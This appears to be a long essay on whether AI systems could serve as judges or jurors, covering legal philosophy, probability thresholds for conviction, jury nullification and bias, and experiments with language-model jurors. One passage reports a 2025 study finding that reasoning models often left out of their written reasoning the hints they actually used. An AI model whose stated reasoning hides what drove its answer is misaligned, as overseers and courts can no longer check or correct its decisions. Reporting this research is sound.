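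Afrouzi tries to avoid that dispute with a thought experiment about a "syntax monster". The monster has studied the patterns of words in existing texts so thoroughly that it can predict, word for word, what any judge would write. Suppose it replaces a judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster's only honest answer is that certain patterns of characters tend to follow others. A Martian who predicted the same ruling from the positions of particles could only answer by describing particles. Neither answer is an attempt to justify taking Tom's money, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave without paying.

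The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast needs no moral basis. Afrouzi argues that a ruling does need one, because people expect a judge to decide for reasons that at least try to justify the result. Today's kind of AI system fails in the same way as the monster, however accurate it becomes, because it decides by statistical correlation. Afrouzi grants that such systems might understand language or even be conscious.

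A model would print reasons along with its ruling. Volokh asks only that these reasons support the result, not that they explain how the model reached it. Afrouzi replies that someone could also find good reasons afterwards for a ruling based on the arrangement of the planets. When a case has no single right answer, the ruling is acceptable partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons, and adding reasons later cannot replace that weighing.

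Human judges fall short of this ideal too. In Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes appeal, the defendant's character seemed to sway the judges, but none of them mentioned it. Afrouzi answers that human failings don't justify using machines. Afrouzi also argues that onlookers can only suspect a human judge of hiding the real basis of a ruling, but can be sure of it with a machine.

That certainty is the weakest part of Afrouzi's argument. When critics say that human reasoning is only neurons firing, Afrouzi objects that they confuse two levels of description, since conscious reasoning happens at a higher level than the cells. But a defender of AI judges could say the same about a model. Correlations may describe how it produces each word, while its reasoning happens at the level of the long passages in which it compares precedents. Afrouzi rejects the comparison because an algorithm reduces to the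 electronics that run it, while conscious reasoning does not reduce to neurons. That is a claim about minds, so the argument does not avoid the philosophy of mind.

Experiments can at least test whether a model's written reasoning is complete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning included the hint only 25 per cent of the time. The figure for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were not legal ones. Still, on this evidence courts should not treat a model's written reasoning as a full record of why it decided as it did, because an appeal court can correct a bad reason only if it appears in the ruling.

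### Who answers for the ruling?

Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagine that surgeons operate on the Chief Justice of the United States after an attack and discover that he is a machine. A company had built the robot, sent it to Harvard Law School and let it develop without interference or a political programme. Nobody outside the company knew, and the robot itself believed it was human. It had already taken part in several landmark rulings. Kerr and Mathen set aside the quality of those rulings and ask whether they were legitimate.

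Kerr and Mathen think that a robot might perform a judge's duties and still be unfit for the office. They doubt that it could take what Hart called the internal point of view. Someone watching a junction can predict that cars will stop at a red light, but a driver who takes the internal point of view treats the light as a reason to stop, and criticises people who don't. Kerr and Mathen also argue that a robot could not mean its oath of office as a promise. They regard justifying a decision as a moral act, which only a member of the community can perform for the people the decision affects.

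The story makes these doubts harder to sustain. The robot has spent its whole career among Americans and presumably believes that the law binds it as it binds everyone else. If it is still not a member of the community, it must lack something that nobody noticed in all that time, and the dispute is again about consciousness. Jack Balkin, who commented on the paper at a conference, recalls in *John Roberts* (2014) that he demurred and argued for avoiding the question, as courts try to do with constitutional questions they need not decide.

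A language model is a less sympathetic candidate than the robot because it has no career or reputation to lose, a court cannot fine or imprison it, and its supplier can replace it with a new version overnight. For some expert work, this would not matter. *Delegation, Relinquishment, and Responsibility*, by Kerr and Jason Millar, argues that robots that consistently outperform human experts should sometimes have the final decision, even when the experts disagree. A patient, for example, mainly wants the right diagnosis and may not care whether the machine can take the blame for a wrong one.

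When a criminal court convicts someone, it both decides that they are guilty and blames them in the name of the public. Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo suggest in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* that for some questions the answer may matter less than how and why someone reached it, and whom the people affected can hold to account. On this view, a convicted person has grounds to object to an AI judge even if a human judge would have reached the same verdict.

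People could take responsibility for a machine's rulings, as governments and companies already do for decisions that no single official made. A court could appoint someone to answer for the model's rulings, and voters could remove the politicians who chose it. The losing party would then have a person to blame. But the appointee would have to either defend reasoning that was not their own or work through the whole case again, and Afrouzi points out that fully reviewing every case would make the machine's decision redundant.

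## What does a jury do besides weigh evidence?

Besides estimating how likely the defendant is to be guilty, jurors decide how much doubt is too much, whether conduct was reckless or reasonable, and occasionally whether to convict a person who plainly broke the law. A machine that made better estimates would therefore not necessarily be a better juror, though it could also make some of these other judgments. The best reason to leave them to people is that the government does not employ jurors and cannot adjust them between cases. However, juries have sometimes used their independence from the government to do great harm, and few defendants are tried by one.

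### The verdict as a calculation

In the late 1960s the legal scholars John Kaplan and Alan Cullison proposed treating a verdict like any other choice under uncertainty, such as whether to drill for oil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives a simple version. A court can make two mistakes. Let F be the cost of convicting an innocent person, A the cost of acquitting a guilty one, and p the probability, given the evidence, that the defendant is guilty. Convicting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the defendant is innocent. Acquitting has an expected cost of p × A. Convicting is therefore the cheaper choice when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

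p > F / (F + A)

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In a civil case, where a mistake either way may be equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which fits the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

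*AI is showing up in court cases*, a 2026 essay in The Conversation by Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, describes a fictional court of this kind. In the film *Mercy*, an AI judge called Maddox can try and execute a defendant within 90 minutes. A police officer accused of murdering his wife starts with a "guilt score" of 97.5 per cent and will live only if he can lower it to 92 per cent. That threshold implies that executing an innocent person is 11.5 times as bad as releasing a murderer (0.92 divided by 0.08). Someone who thought it a hundred times as bad would set the threshold at 99 per cent, and the officer would go free without having to lower his score.

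How many mistakes of each kind a court makes depends on which cases prosecutors bring, as well as on where the line is set. Suppose 1,000 defendants come to trial and the evidence makes each of them 95 per cent likely to be guilty. A court that convicts above 91 per cent would convict them all, including about 50 innocent people, and no guilty person would be acquitted. Blackstone's ratio, used this way, describes how bad each mistake is rather than how many a court will make.

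No evidence can settle whether the ratio should be two, ten or a hundred, because choosing it is a moral judgement about how much risk to impose on one person for the safety of others. American courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, and some refuse to define it at all, so each jury in effect sets its own standard. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Laurence Tribe (1971) argued that if anyone is to make this calculation, it should be lawmakers, partly because defendants deserve equal treatment and partly because jurors who hope the accused is guilty might relax the standard. But he also saw a danger in relying on lawmakers, because the voters who matter most to them often run little risk of a false arrest. A lower standard would do those voters little harm, whereas jurors are more likely to come from the groups it would hurt.

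The operator of an AI juror would face the same choice. They could give it a numerical threshold, which the public could at least debate. If they gave it only the words "reasonable doubt", the model would apply whatever threshold its training had produced, which perhaps nobody had chosen deliberately.

### Trial by mathematics

Tribe argued against proposals to have jurors combine evidence by formula. One of his examples was the trial of a couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, for a robbery in Los Angeles. Witnesses had described a blonde white woman with a ponytail, and a Black man with a beard and moustache driving a yellow car. The couple seemed to match. The prosecutor had a mathematics instructor assume a probability for each of six features, such as one in ten for the ponytail and one in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Multiplying them gave one in 12 million, and the jury convicted.

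The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. The prosecutor had no evidence for the six probabilities, and he was wrong to multiply them because some of the features go together, as beards and moustaches do. He also confused the chance that a random couple would match with the chance that a matching couple was innocent. Among 24 million couples, about two should match, so a couple with no other evidence against it would have roughly an even chance of being innocent.

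A competent statistician would avoid these errors, and so would a current AI model. Tribe's other main example is harder to dismiss, because it came from two careful advocates of the method, Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley. A man's girlfriend has died of a knife wound, and a palm print on the knife resembles his. The other evidence makes it 25 per cent likely that he killed her, and one person in 1,000 has such a print. Their formula puts the chance that he did it at 99.7 per cent. But they assumed that the killer was certain to leave a print and that nobody had framed the boyfriend. When Tribe allowed a 10 per cent chance that a guilty man would leave no matching print, and a 10 per cent chance that someone had framed an innocent one, the result fell from far above Blackstone's line to 75 per cent, far below it. Nobody had evidence for either set of assumptions.

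Tribe concluded that people who calculate tend to neglect what they cannot measure. His objection is weaker against a language model, which can address the possibility of a frame-up in words, as a juror would. It still applies to any court that turns such guesses into a single score, because a figure of 97.5 per cent looks equally exact whether it comes from a large study or a hunch.

Even an accurate probability of guilt would trouble Tribe. A jury that knowingly convicts at 95 per cent accepts a one-in-twenty chance of punishing an innocent person. Every legal system convicts some innocent people, but Tribe saw a moral difference between jurors who make a mistake while trying to be certain and jurors who decide that a measured risk is worth taking. He also feared for the presumption of innocence, which obliges jurors to suspend judgement until they have heard the defence. They cannot do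 that if someone asks them for a probability at the start. The officer in *Mercy* has lost this protection, since his trial begins with his probability of guilt at 97.5 per cent and he has to bring that figure down.

But the risk exists whether or not anyone measures it. Daniel Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, suggests that people may distrust statistics only because they make the risk of error plain, while an eyewitness may be wrong just as often with no figure to show it. Tribe accepted that candour has value, but his argument holds only if the public's faith that courts insist on certainty does more good than stating the risk would, and he offered no evidence that it does. An innocent defendant would prefer courts to state the risk if that led to fewer wrongful convictions.

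### The hundred prisoners

A high probability may also be the wrong kind of proof. In a puzzle that goes back to the legal scholar Charles Nesson, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. One takes no part, and nobody can tell which. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, well above 91 per cent, so a court that followed the formula would have to convict all 100, knowing that one was innocent. Most people who consider the case think the court should convict none of them.

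In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, Lewis Ross reviews philosophers' explanations for this. One is that the evidence against a prisoner would be the same if he were the innocent one, whereas an eyewitness who saw him standing aside would normally say so. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher connect this to the purpose of criminal law, because a prisoner has less reason to stay out of the attack if the court will convict him either way. Ross doubts that such cases are common enough to affect how people behave.

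Martin Smith's explanation is that only some errors need explaining. If an eyewitness names the wrong man, something must have gone wrong, such as poor light or a lie. If the statistics point to the wrong prisoner, nothing has gone wrong, because one of the hundred had to be innocent. Ross objects that a psychologist who knows how often eyewitnesses err may not need a special explanation for one more error, and it would be odd if that knowledge made eyewitness testimony worthless.

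Other philosophers hold that a court must know the defendant is guilty before convicting. That seems too strict. If honest witnesses are all mistaken, a careful jury may reasonably convict an innocent defendant, even though it can't know he is guilty. Others object that relying on group statistics fails to treat the accused as an individual. This is a good reason to worry about racial profiling, but the objection is weaker when the defendant is a bus company whose bus probably injured a pedestrian.

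A few writers reject the intuition and call the preference for eyewitnesses a bias. Refusing statistics can be unjust. Workers with fatal diseases from asbestos often could not prove which of several negligent employers had caused their illness, and British courts allowed them to rely on statistics about exposure. Ross also describes a version of the prison case in which police recapture one prisoner and his DNA matches the main profile on the murder weapon, with a one-in-ten-million chance of a coincidental match. Convicting him seems reasonable, although the evidence is arguably still statistical. Ross concludes that no single answer fits every case.

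A court using an AI juror therefore needs to know what evidence the score is based on, as well as how high it is. A program that scored defendants by how often people of their age and neighbourhood commit crimes would repeat the mistake in the prison yard puzzle, however accurate it was on average. A model that compared the testimony of two witnesses would be using evidence about the particular defendant. The puzzle is a reason not to convict just because a score passes a threshold, whether a person or a machine applies it.

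### How much doubt is reasonable?

Jurors also supply standards that the law leaves open. In many places a person can commit murder by killing recklessly, without intending to kill. Ross asks whether it is reckless enough for murder to throw a single punch in a bar fight, shove someone into a cycle lane, or hit a golf ball at someone from a great distance. Even after a witness has described the punch, someone has to decide what people may expect of one another in a bar. The philosopher John Gardner called words like "reckless" and "unreasonable" buck-passers, because lawmakers cannot list every reckless act in advance and so pass the decision to whoever hears the case. A judge could also make that decision, so the argument so far supports judgement but not juries in particular.

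The "reasonable doubt" standard also leaves responsibility to the jury, and Chakravarti thinks machines cannot take it on. On this view, an AI tool measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors must consider what kind of doubt they have and whether it calls for more discussion or shows that the evidence is too weak. Citing Cantwell Smith's distinction between calculation and judgement, Chakravarti adds that a jury needs judgement to take responsibility for its decision.

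The contrast between amounts and kinds of doubt applies better to Judge Maddox than to a language model. A model can point out that a witness stood too far away or that the police never tested the knife, and recommend looking into either again. The point about responsibility is stronger, and Chakravarti supports it by citing the legal historian James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to the Middle Ages. Christian jurors were afraid to judge and punish, which they believed was God's role. By the 1700s, courts had adopted the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt", which on Whitman's account served more to reassure jurors than to protect defendants. Unanimity gave jurors what Whitman calls "moral comfort", since twelve people could share the responsibility.

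This history helps explain why the standard describes a state of mind rather than a number, but it does not show that a machine would apply the standard worse than a person. If the purpose today is to protect innocent people, human and machine jurors should be judged by how often they convict innocent defendants. Sharing responsibility may even hurt a defendant, because a juror who bears a twelfth of the blame may find it easier to convict.

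Chakravarti's better argument is that a community should punish someone only if some of its members are willing to face what they are doing and answer for it. Henderson's idea of role-reversibility, that those who judge should be open to judgement by the same process, is a more precise version of this argument.

People often call juries democratic for a similar reason, though twelve people are a poor substitute for the millions who elect a legislature. Ross argues more carefully that nobody can hold a referendum on every bar fight the law leaves open, so a panel of citizens is the next best way to find out how the community would apply its law. A model trained on good surveys might predict the community's view more accurately than twelve people could. But survey respondents have not spent a week listening to the witnesses, and they would not have decided the case themselves even if the model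 predicted their views correctly.

### Acquitting against the law

The jury's most distinctive power is nullification, or acquitting a defendant despite proof of guilt. In 1670 a London judge ordered a jury to convict a Quaker of preaching in public, which he had clearly done. The jurors refused, and the judge threatened to lock them up "without meat, drink, fire, and tobacco" until they gave the verdict he wanted. One juror, Edward Bushel, challenged his punishment, and English law came to accept that judges may not punish jurors for their verdict. In Britain and the United States a jury's acquittal is normally final, and because jurors give no reasons, nobody can prove why they acquitted.

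Jurors may object to a law, to its use in a particular case, or to the punishment. In 2021 a London jury acquitted Extinction Rebellion protesters of criminal damage to Shell's headquarters, although, as Ross notes, the evidence was overwhelming. Medieval English law imposed death for many crimes. A condemned woman could escape execution by pleading pregnancy, and the "jury of matrons" that examined her often found her pregnant when she was not.

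The same secrecy protects jurors who acquit out of prejudice. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black boy of 14. The men later admitted the killing in a magazine interview. Ross therefore treats whether a juror should ever acquit against the law as a separate question from whether the state should encourage it. Someone can admire the jurors who protected the Quaker and still not want judges to invite every jury to acquit against the law.

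An AI juror could nullify too, if its instructions allowed it. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, whether the result was just had little effect on models told to follow the law, so a court would probably have to ask for nullification. Officials would then decide when a juror may defy them. A government that disliked an acquittal could also change the model before the next trial, whereas it has no hold over the jurors in the Shell case, who have gone back to their ordinary lives. This argument holds even if human jurors are no wiser or kinder than a machine. It would be weaker if a body independent of the government controlled the model, but that body would need as much protection from political pressure as jurors already have.

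### The record of real juries

Nobody knows how well juries weigh evidence. Their deliberations are secret, and in some countries revealing them is a crime, so most researchers study volunteers, who typically read about an invented case and fill in a questionnaire. Ross doubts that they decide as they would if someone's liberty depended on it. He lists worries that real jurors may misunderstand the judge's directions or the statistics behind a DNA match, and that gruesome evidence or a lawyer's rhetoric may sway them. Some writers want to abolish juries in rape trials because they think jurors believe myths about rape. By one count, under 2 per cent of rape allegations in England and Wales end in a conviction, but many cases fail before they reach a court, and an analysis Ross cites suggests that juries do not convict markedly less often in sexual cases.

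Racial bias in juries is better documented. In *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, Elie Mystal (2026) calls the idea of blind justice "a pure fiction" and argues that Black Americans suffer acutely from its failure. Louisiana long allowed non-unanimous jury convictions under a rule from an 1898 convention whose leaders wanted to make Black jurors' votes count for nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice only in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020). In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), a juror had told the others that he thought the defendant was guilty because he was Mexican. The Court held that a judge may look into a jury's deliberations when there is such clear evidence of racial bias.

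In defence of juries, The Conversation's *Jurors aren't impartial* (2025) argues that discussion exposes each juror's biases to challenge, while a single decision-maker's may go unchallenged. The Colorado case only partly supports this, because two jurors did report the remark, but only after the jury had convicted.

Having twelve jurors does not guarantee accuracy either. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet implies that if 11 jurors vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. But real jurors discuss the case before they vote, so one forceful person can mislead the rest.

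Juries are also bound to be inconsistent as long as each one decides for itself what doubt is reasonable. Two defendants could face identical evidence, and one might go to prison because his jury required 80 per cent certainty while the other jury required 95. The convicted defendant would never learn whether the jurors had disbelieved an alibi, misread the law or disliked his manner. A model has an advantage here because researchers can change a defendant's race, run the same case a thousand times and measure the difference in verdicts. They can't do that with a real jury, though simulated juries allow similar tests.

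Few defendants face a jury, because most cases go to magistrates or end in a guilty plea. Edward Hodgson notes in *The (electric) lamp* that almost any proposal to restrict juries in Britain still meets fierce opposition. Juries also influence plea bargains, in which defendants plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence. A defendant who faces ten years in prison and thinks a jury is 70 per cent likely to convict may accept any offer below seven years. An innocent person could make the same calculation and plead guilty without a jury ever hearing the case.

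### What the Constitution guarantees

American lawmakers could not simply replace jurors with a model. Article III of the U.S. Constitution requires jury trials for all federal crimes except in cases of impeachment, and the Sixth Amendment gives the accused a right to an "impartial jury" from the state and district where the crime took place. The Supreme Court extended this right to state courts in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968). The right does not cover petty offences, usually those with a maximum sentence of six months or less. The Seventh Amendment preserves juries in many federal civil cases but does not bind the states. The Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution also requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal cases. The majority wrote of "a subjective state of certitude" and did not specify a probability.

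The Sixth Amendment does not say that jurors must be human, since nobody in the eighteenth century had a reason to specify it. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed juries of six and called the number twelve a historical accident. But it found the essence of a jury in the "commonsense judgment of a group of laymen", and in the community participation and shared responsibility that come with it. An AI juror would not fit that description, no matter how accurate its verdicts were.

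A defendant can give up the right to a jury, though in federal court the prosecutor and the judge must agree. Prosecutors might one day offer shorter sentences to defendants who accept a machine's verdict, much as they now reward guilty pleas, and courts would have to decide whether to allow it. An innocent person who expected jurors to be prejudiced might prefer the machine even without that offer.

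## Do AI jurors decide as human jurors do?

Models often come close to the average human answer, but they disagree with one another much less than people do. When researchers ask what counts as reasonable, most models answer in the middle of the human range, and when the facts change, their answers usually shift in the same direction as people's. They are worse at imitating how individual jurors weigh a piece of trial evidence. None of the studies below put models and human juries through the same full trial. The evidence comes from one demonstration and several experiments on parts of a juror's job.

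### The trial of Henry Justus

On 24 October 2025, the University of North Carolina School of Law held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok as the jury. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case, which law professor Joseph Kennedy adapted from one he had defended in juvenile court. Henry Justus, a Black 17-year-old at a mostly white school, was charged with helping to rob Victor Fehler, who was 15 and white. Another student had demanded money from Fehler. Fehler testified that Justus stood behind him with a "menacing" stare, and that he would have had a chance to run away if Justus had not been there. Justus testified that he never moved towards Fehler and knew nothing about the robbery. The verdict depended on whether Justus had meant to help or had merely been present.

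Cade's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* describes a mock trial in which law students played the lawyers and witnesses, and a librarian gave the AI jurors a live transcript. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction because Fehler had identified the defendant, Justus, immediately and consistently. Claude favoured acquittal, and Grok was "torn". ChatGPT changed its position after receiving the other models' answers, and all three agreed on "not guilty" after nearly 13 minutes.

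Observers found the models' discussion narrow. In UNC School of Law's *From Brainstorming to Juror?* (2025), the law student Eli Lynn complains that the models kept returning to the difference between being present and being an accomplice. They seemed to ignore whether Justus knew the other students, which might have helped a jury infer his intent. Eisha Jain, a law professor on a panel after the trial, found the discussion lacking in the personal experience that jurors draw on, such as memories of how they made decisions at 15. Jain also doubted that the models would consider nullification or why the case was in a criminal court at all.

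Another panellist, the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, noticed that when models' answers were undecided, their confidence scores were around 0.55. Nobody had established what these scores measured. If they were probabilities of guilt, they were far too low for a conviction, and a juror who understood the standard of proof would have voted to acquit.

In the real case, a judge convicted the teenager quickly and an appeal court upheld the conviction. Comparing that outcome with the chatbots' verdict can't show who was right, because the judge heard different witnesses and lawyers, and no human jury watched the students' version. Even if one had, another human jury might have reached a different verdict. If 60 per cent of human juries would convict on this evidence, the other 40 per cent would agree with the chatbots. Kennedy said only that a real trial would end in a guilty verdict "a number of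 times". Showing the same recorded trial to many human juries and many AI juries would show whether their verdicts differ, but not which verdict was correct, because only the teenager knows what he intended.

### Deliberating in character

Models changed their positions in North Carolina but hardly ever did in another experiment. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had twelve copies of a model play the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The copies argued about the film's murder case and voted every twelve turns. If three votes in a row brought no change, the program declared a hung jury, meaning one that cannot agree.

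Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without a verdict. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run, with or without an instruction to keep an open mind. Jurors played by Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, changed two votes per run without that instruction and six with it. Llama also produced the only verdict, an acquittal, in a run where the jurors had no assigned starting vote.

Ersoz attributes this to the heavier training that makes GPT-4o safe and consistent. But the two models differ in many other ways, and each version of the experiment had only three runs. The instructions also gave each character biases and, in most runs, an opening vote, so a juror who refused to change its vote may have been staying in character. A film script also isn't evidence of how real juries behave. Still, the experiment suggests that a court could get a very different deliberation by choosing another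 model or rewriting a few lines of instructions.

### When the defendant speaks

Defendants have to decide whether to testify, and testifying may win sympathy or hurt their case. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested how models playing jurors respond to defendants' statements. The test, JuryBench, has 500 invented criminal cases, which GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. In one, a woman who stabbed her partner during a fight argues that she feared for her life. Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it.

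Twenty models each played 12 jurors, whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. They decided every case with and without a statement from the defendant, making more than 400,000 decisions. Wu scored the severity of each decision from 0 (an acquittal) to 15 (the most serious crime) and measured how the score changed when the juror received the statement.

Depending on the model, between 68 and 86 per cent of decisions stayed the same. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made the average decision slightly harsher. Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher in 13.7 per cent of decisions and more lenient in 7.9 per cent, whereas Gemini 3 Flash became more lenient almost three times as often as it became harsher. Some AI jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, as people sometimes do. Other changes may be random. GPT-5.5 became harsher in about 9 per cent of decisions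 and more lenient in about 9 per cent, which is roughly what would happen if the statement had no effect and the model's answers varied between runs.

The most consistent influence was whether the juror and the defendant had similar backgrounds. Wu gave each juror a political score from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal), and scored each defendant on the same scale based on which side was more likely to sympathise with them. Multiplying the two scores gives the "background fit". For a defendant at +3, a liberal juror at +4 has a fit of +12 and a conservative juror at −4 has a fit of −12. For most models, a better fit made the juror's statement more helpful to the defendant. Conservative jurors were also harsher than liberal ones.

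Wu points out that studies of human jurors have found similar patterns. However, the models were told to play people with stated politics, and another model had based the defendants on stereotypes. The AI jurors may have favoured their own side because such characters usually do so in text. Simulations like this could help a lawyer rehearse a speech. They are weaker evidence of how a model would decide as a juror without an assigned character, since a court would have no reason to give it a political party.

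### What people call reasonable

Jurors also have to decide what is reasonable. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 such questions to 26 models, 20 times each, and to 500 people. One question was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. They asked half the people for a reasonable amount and the other half for an ideal one.

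The models' answers were mostly within the human range, and Patel and colleagues conclude that models track people's judgements fairly well. They also list questions on which the models' typical answers differed from people's in a way that favoured governments or companies. The table shows the median, or middle, answers to some of these questions.

| What is a reasonable amount? | People | Models |
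|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |

The models may have been recalling the law in some cases rather than taking the government's side. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, which was also the models' median answer. Almost all of them also answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, a figure that appears in many state laws, while people's answers varied much more. If the models were recalling the law, they gave a legal rule when the question asked for a judgement. A jury deciding whether a landlord's notice was reasonable is supposed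 to consider the circumstances, since a burst pipe calls for less warning than a routine inspection.

Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and better-educated people than to those of other people. The groups themselves differed clearly on only three questions.

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether models respond to the same features of a case as people do by repeating three published experiments with about 10,000 simulated decisions. Each decision came from a new session with no memory of the others, so a model could not adjust its answers to be consistent with earlier ones.

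One experiment concerned negligence. On a 21-point scale, people had judged someone who skipped a safety precaution 5 points more harshly if 90 per cent of others took it than if 10 per cent did. Whether the precaution was cheap made a difference of only about 1 point, which could have been chance. The models also gave more weight to what others did than to cost, but both effects were larger than in people, at 9.7 points for what others did and 4.4 for cost.

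This result is impressive because legal textbooks teach nearly the opposite, as in the case of the tugboats without radios. A model that had only memorised the textbooks should have given more weight to cost than to custom. But the result also means that a model can resemble ordinary people by giving custom more weight than the law does.

In another experiment, a shop assistant lies to a customer who is buying something only to earn reward points. People thought a lie about the points mattered more to the customer than a lie about what the product was, yet they thought the customer had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Seven of eight models reproduced this odd combination, but their consent ratings were much lower overall, averaging 2.4 out of 7 for the lie about points, compared with 4.7 among people. The third experiment involved a fee hidden in small print. Like people,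 every model gave a higher rating to whether a court would enforce the fee than to whether the customer had agreed to it, and gave the lowest rating to whether the fee was fair.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at judging how much it matters. That may be enough for a lawyer choosing which argument to lead with, but not for a verdict, which often depends on whether a consideration is strong enough to change the outcome.

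### Simulated juries as a research tool

Lawyers pay for mock juries, and companies now sell cheaper simulated ones. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) tested whether these simulations match real people. When they first asked models to invent a realistic jury, the jurors included Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*, and a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ.

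They then recruited about 1,200 Americans eligible for jury service. Each read about two men, George and William, on trial for the same robbery. George had confessed, naming William in one version of the confession and mentioning only "the other person" in another. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find William guilty. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then answered as jurors with the same sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education as each participant.

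| | Average error | Average lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

The average error is the average distance between a model's ratings and those of the people it was imitating. The lean shows whether its ratings were too high or too low overall. Harrington and Stillwell compare the errors with a human figure of 2.03 and conclude that even GPT-4.1 did worse than people.

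That comparison is unfair to the models, because 2.03 is how far people were from their own group's average. Suppose a third of jurors give a rating of 2, a third give 5 and a third give 8. A model that always answers 5 has an average error of 2. A model that answers 2, 5 and 8 equally often, but not always for the right person, imitates the group better yet has a larger average error, about 2.7. GPT-4.1's error therefore doesn't show that it predicted a juror's rating less well than another juror would have.

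Claude's lean is a more serious failure. When the confession did not name William, Claude's average rating was below 2, while people's was around 6. Claude's caution made it a bad simulation of jurors, but it may be closer to what courts want from them. Judges commonly tell jurors not to use one defendant's confession against another, and the Supreme Court cases behind the experiment concern when jurors can be trusted to obey that instruction.

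Harrington and Stillwell also trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on their participants' answers, and its ratings came much closer to the human ones. They had not yet set aside any answers for testing, so the improvement may not carry over to new cases.

### The same average, a different jury

A jury could have six members who think a defendant is 70 per cent likely to be guilty and six who think 98 per cent, an average of 84 per cent. If each juror convicts only above 91 per cent, the threshold that follows from Blackstone's ratio, they split six to six and have a disagreement to discuss. Twelve copies of a model that matched the average perfectly would all answer 84 per cent and acquit without discussion.

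Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show how strong this tendency can be. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. In 200 separate attempts, it answered A every time. When they asked for the whole distribution in one answer, it correctly gave 70 and 30. The model could not simulate the members of a divided group one at a time, even though it could describe the group as a whole. The training that makes models follow instructions seems to make the problem worse.

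Newer models differ widely in how much of the variation among people they reproduce. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine thinking, found that repeated answers from GPT-5.2 reproduced 72 per cent of it, compared with 38 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 per cent for Claude Opus. The share also depends on the task. Simulated survey respondents reproduced only about a quarter of the real spread of opinion in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), but about 85 per cent in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), more than a standard statistical model did.

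A court could use models from different companies, as the North Carolina trial did, though 26 models from six companies still agreed about the landlord. It could also give each juror a different character. The characters in JuryBench disagreed, but whoever writes the characters decides how many sceptics the jury will have. They may also be unlike any real person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) found that models could match the overall answers to each survey question while producing respondents whose combinations of answers did not match real people's.

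Twelve votes are a useful check only if the jurors make different mistakes. In Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority is right more often than a single juror because the jurors vote independently. Copies of an AI juror that always agree are right no more often than one copy. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, since a juror who votes at random doesn't help a defendant, and identical jurors would at least treat identical cases alike.

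### Predicting a verdict and giving one

Since models describe a group better than they imitate its members, a court might ask a model how the community would decide, which could help with some questions. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a television advertisement had offered for Pepsi points. The judge dismissed his claim because no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. Arbel suggests that judges could check intuitions like this against a model's prediction, much as they check a dictionary, and explain why if they depart from it.

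A criminal verdict is harder to replace with a prediction. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70 per cent of local people would vote to convict. The chance that twelve of them picked at random would all start out in favour of conviction is 0.7¹², or about 1.4 per cent. The prediction does not show what those twelve would decide after deliberating, or whether the court should convict when nearly a third of the community would not.

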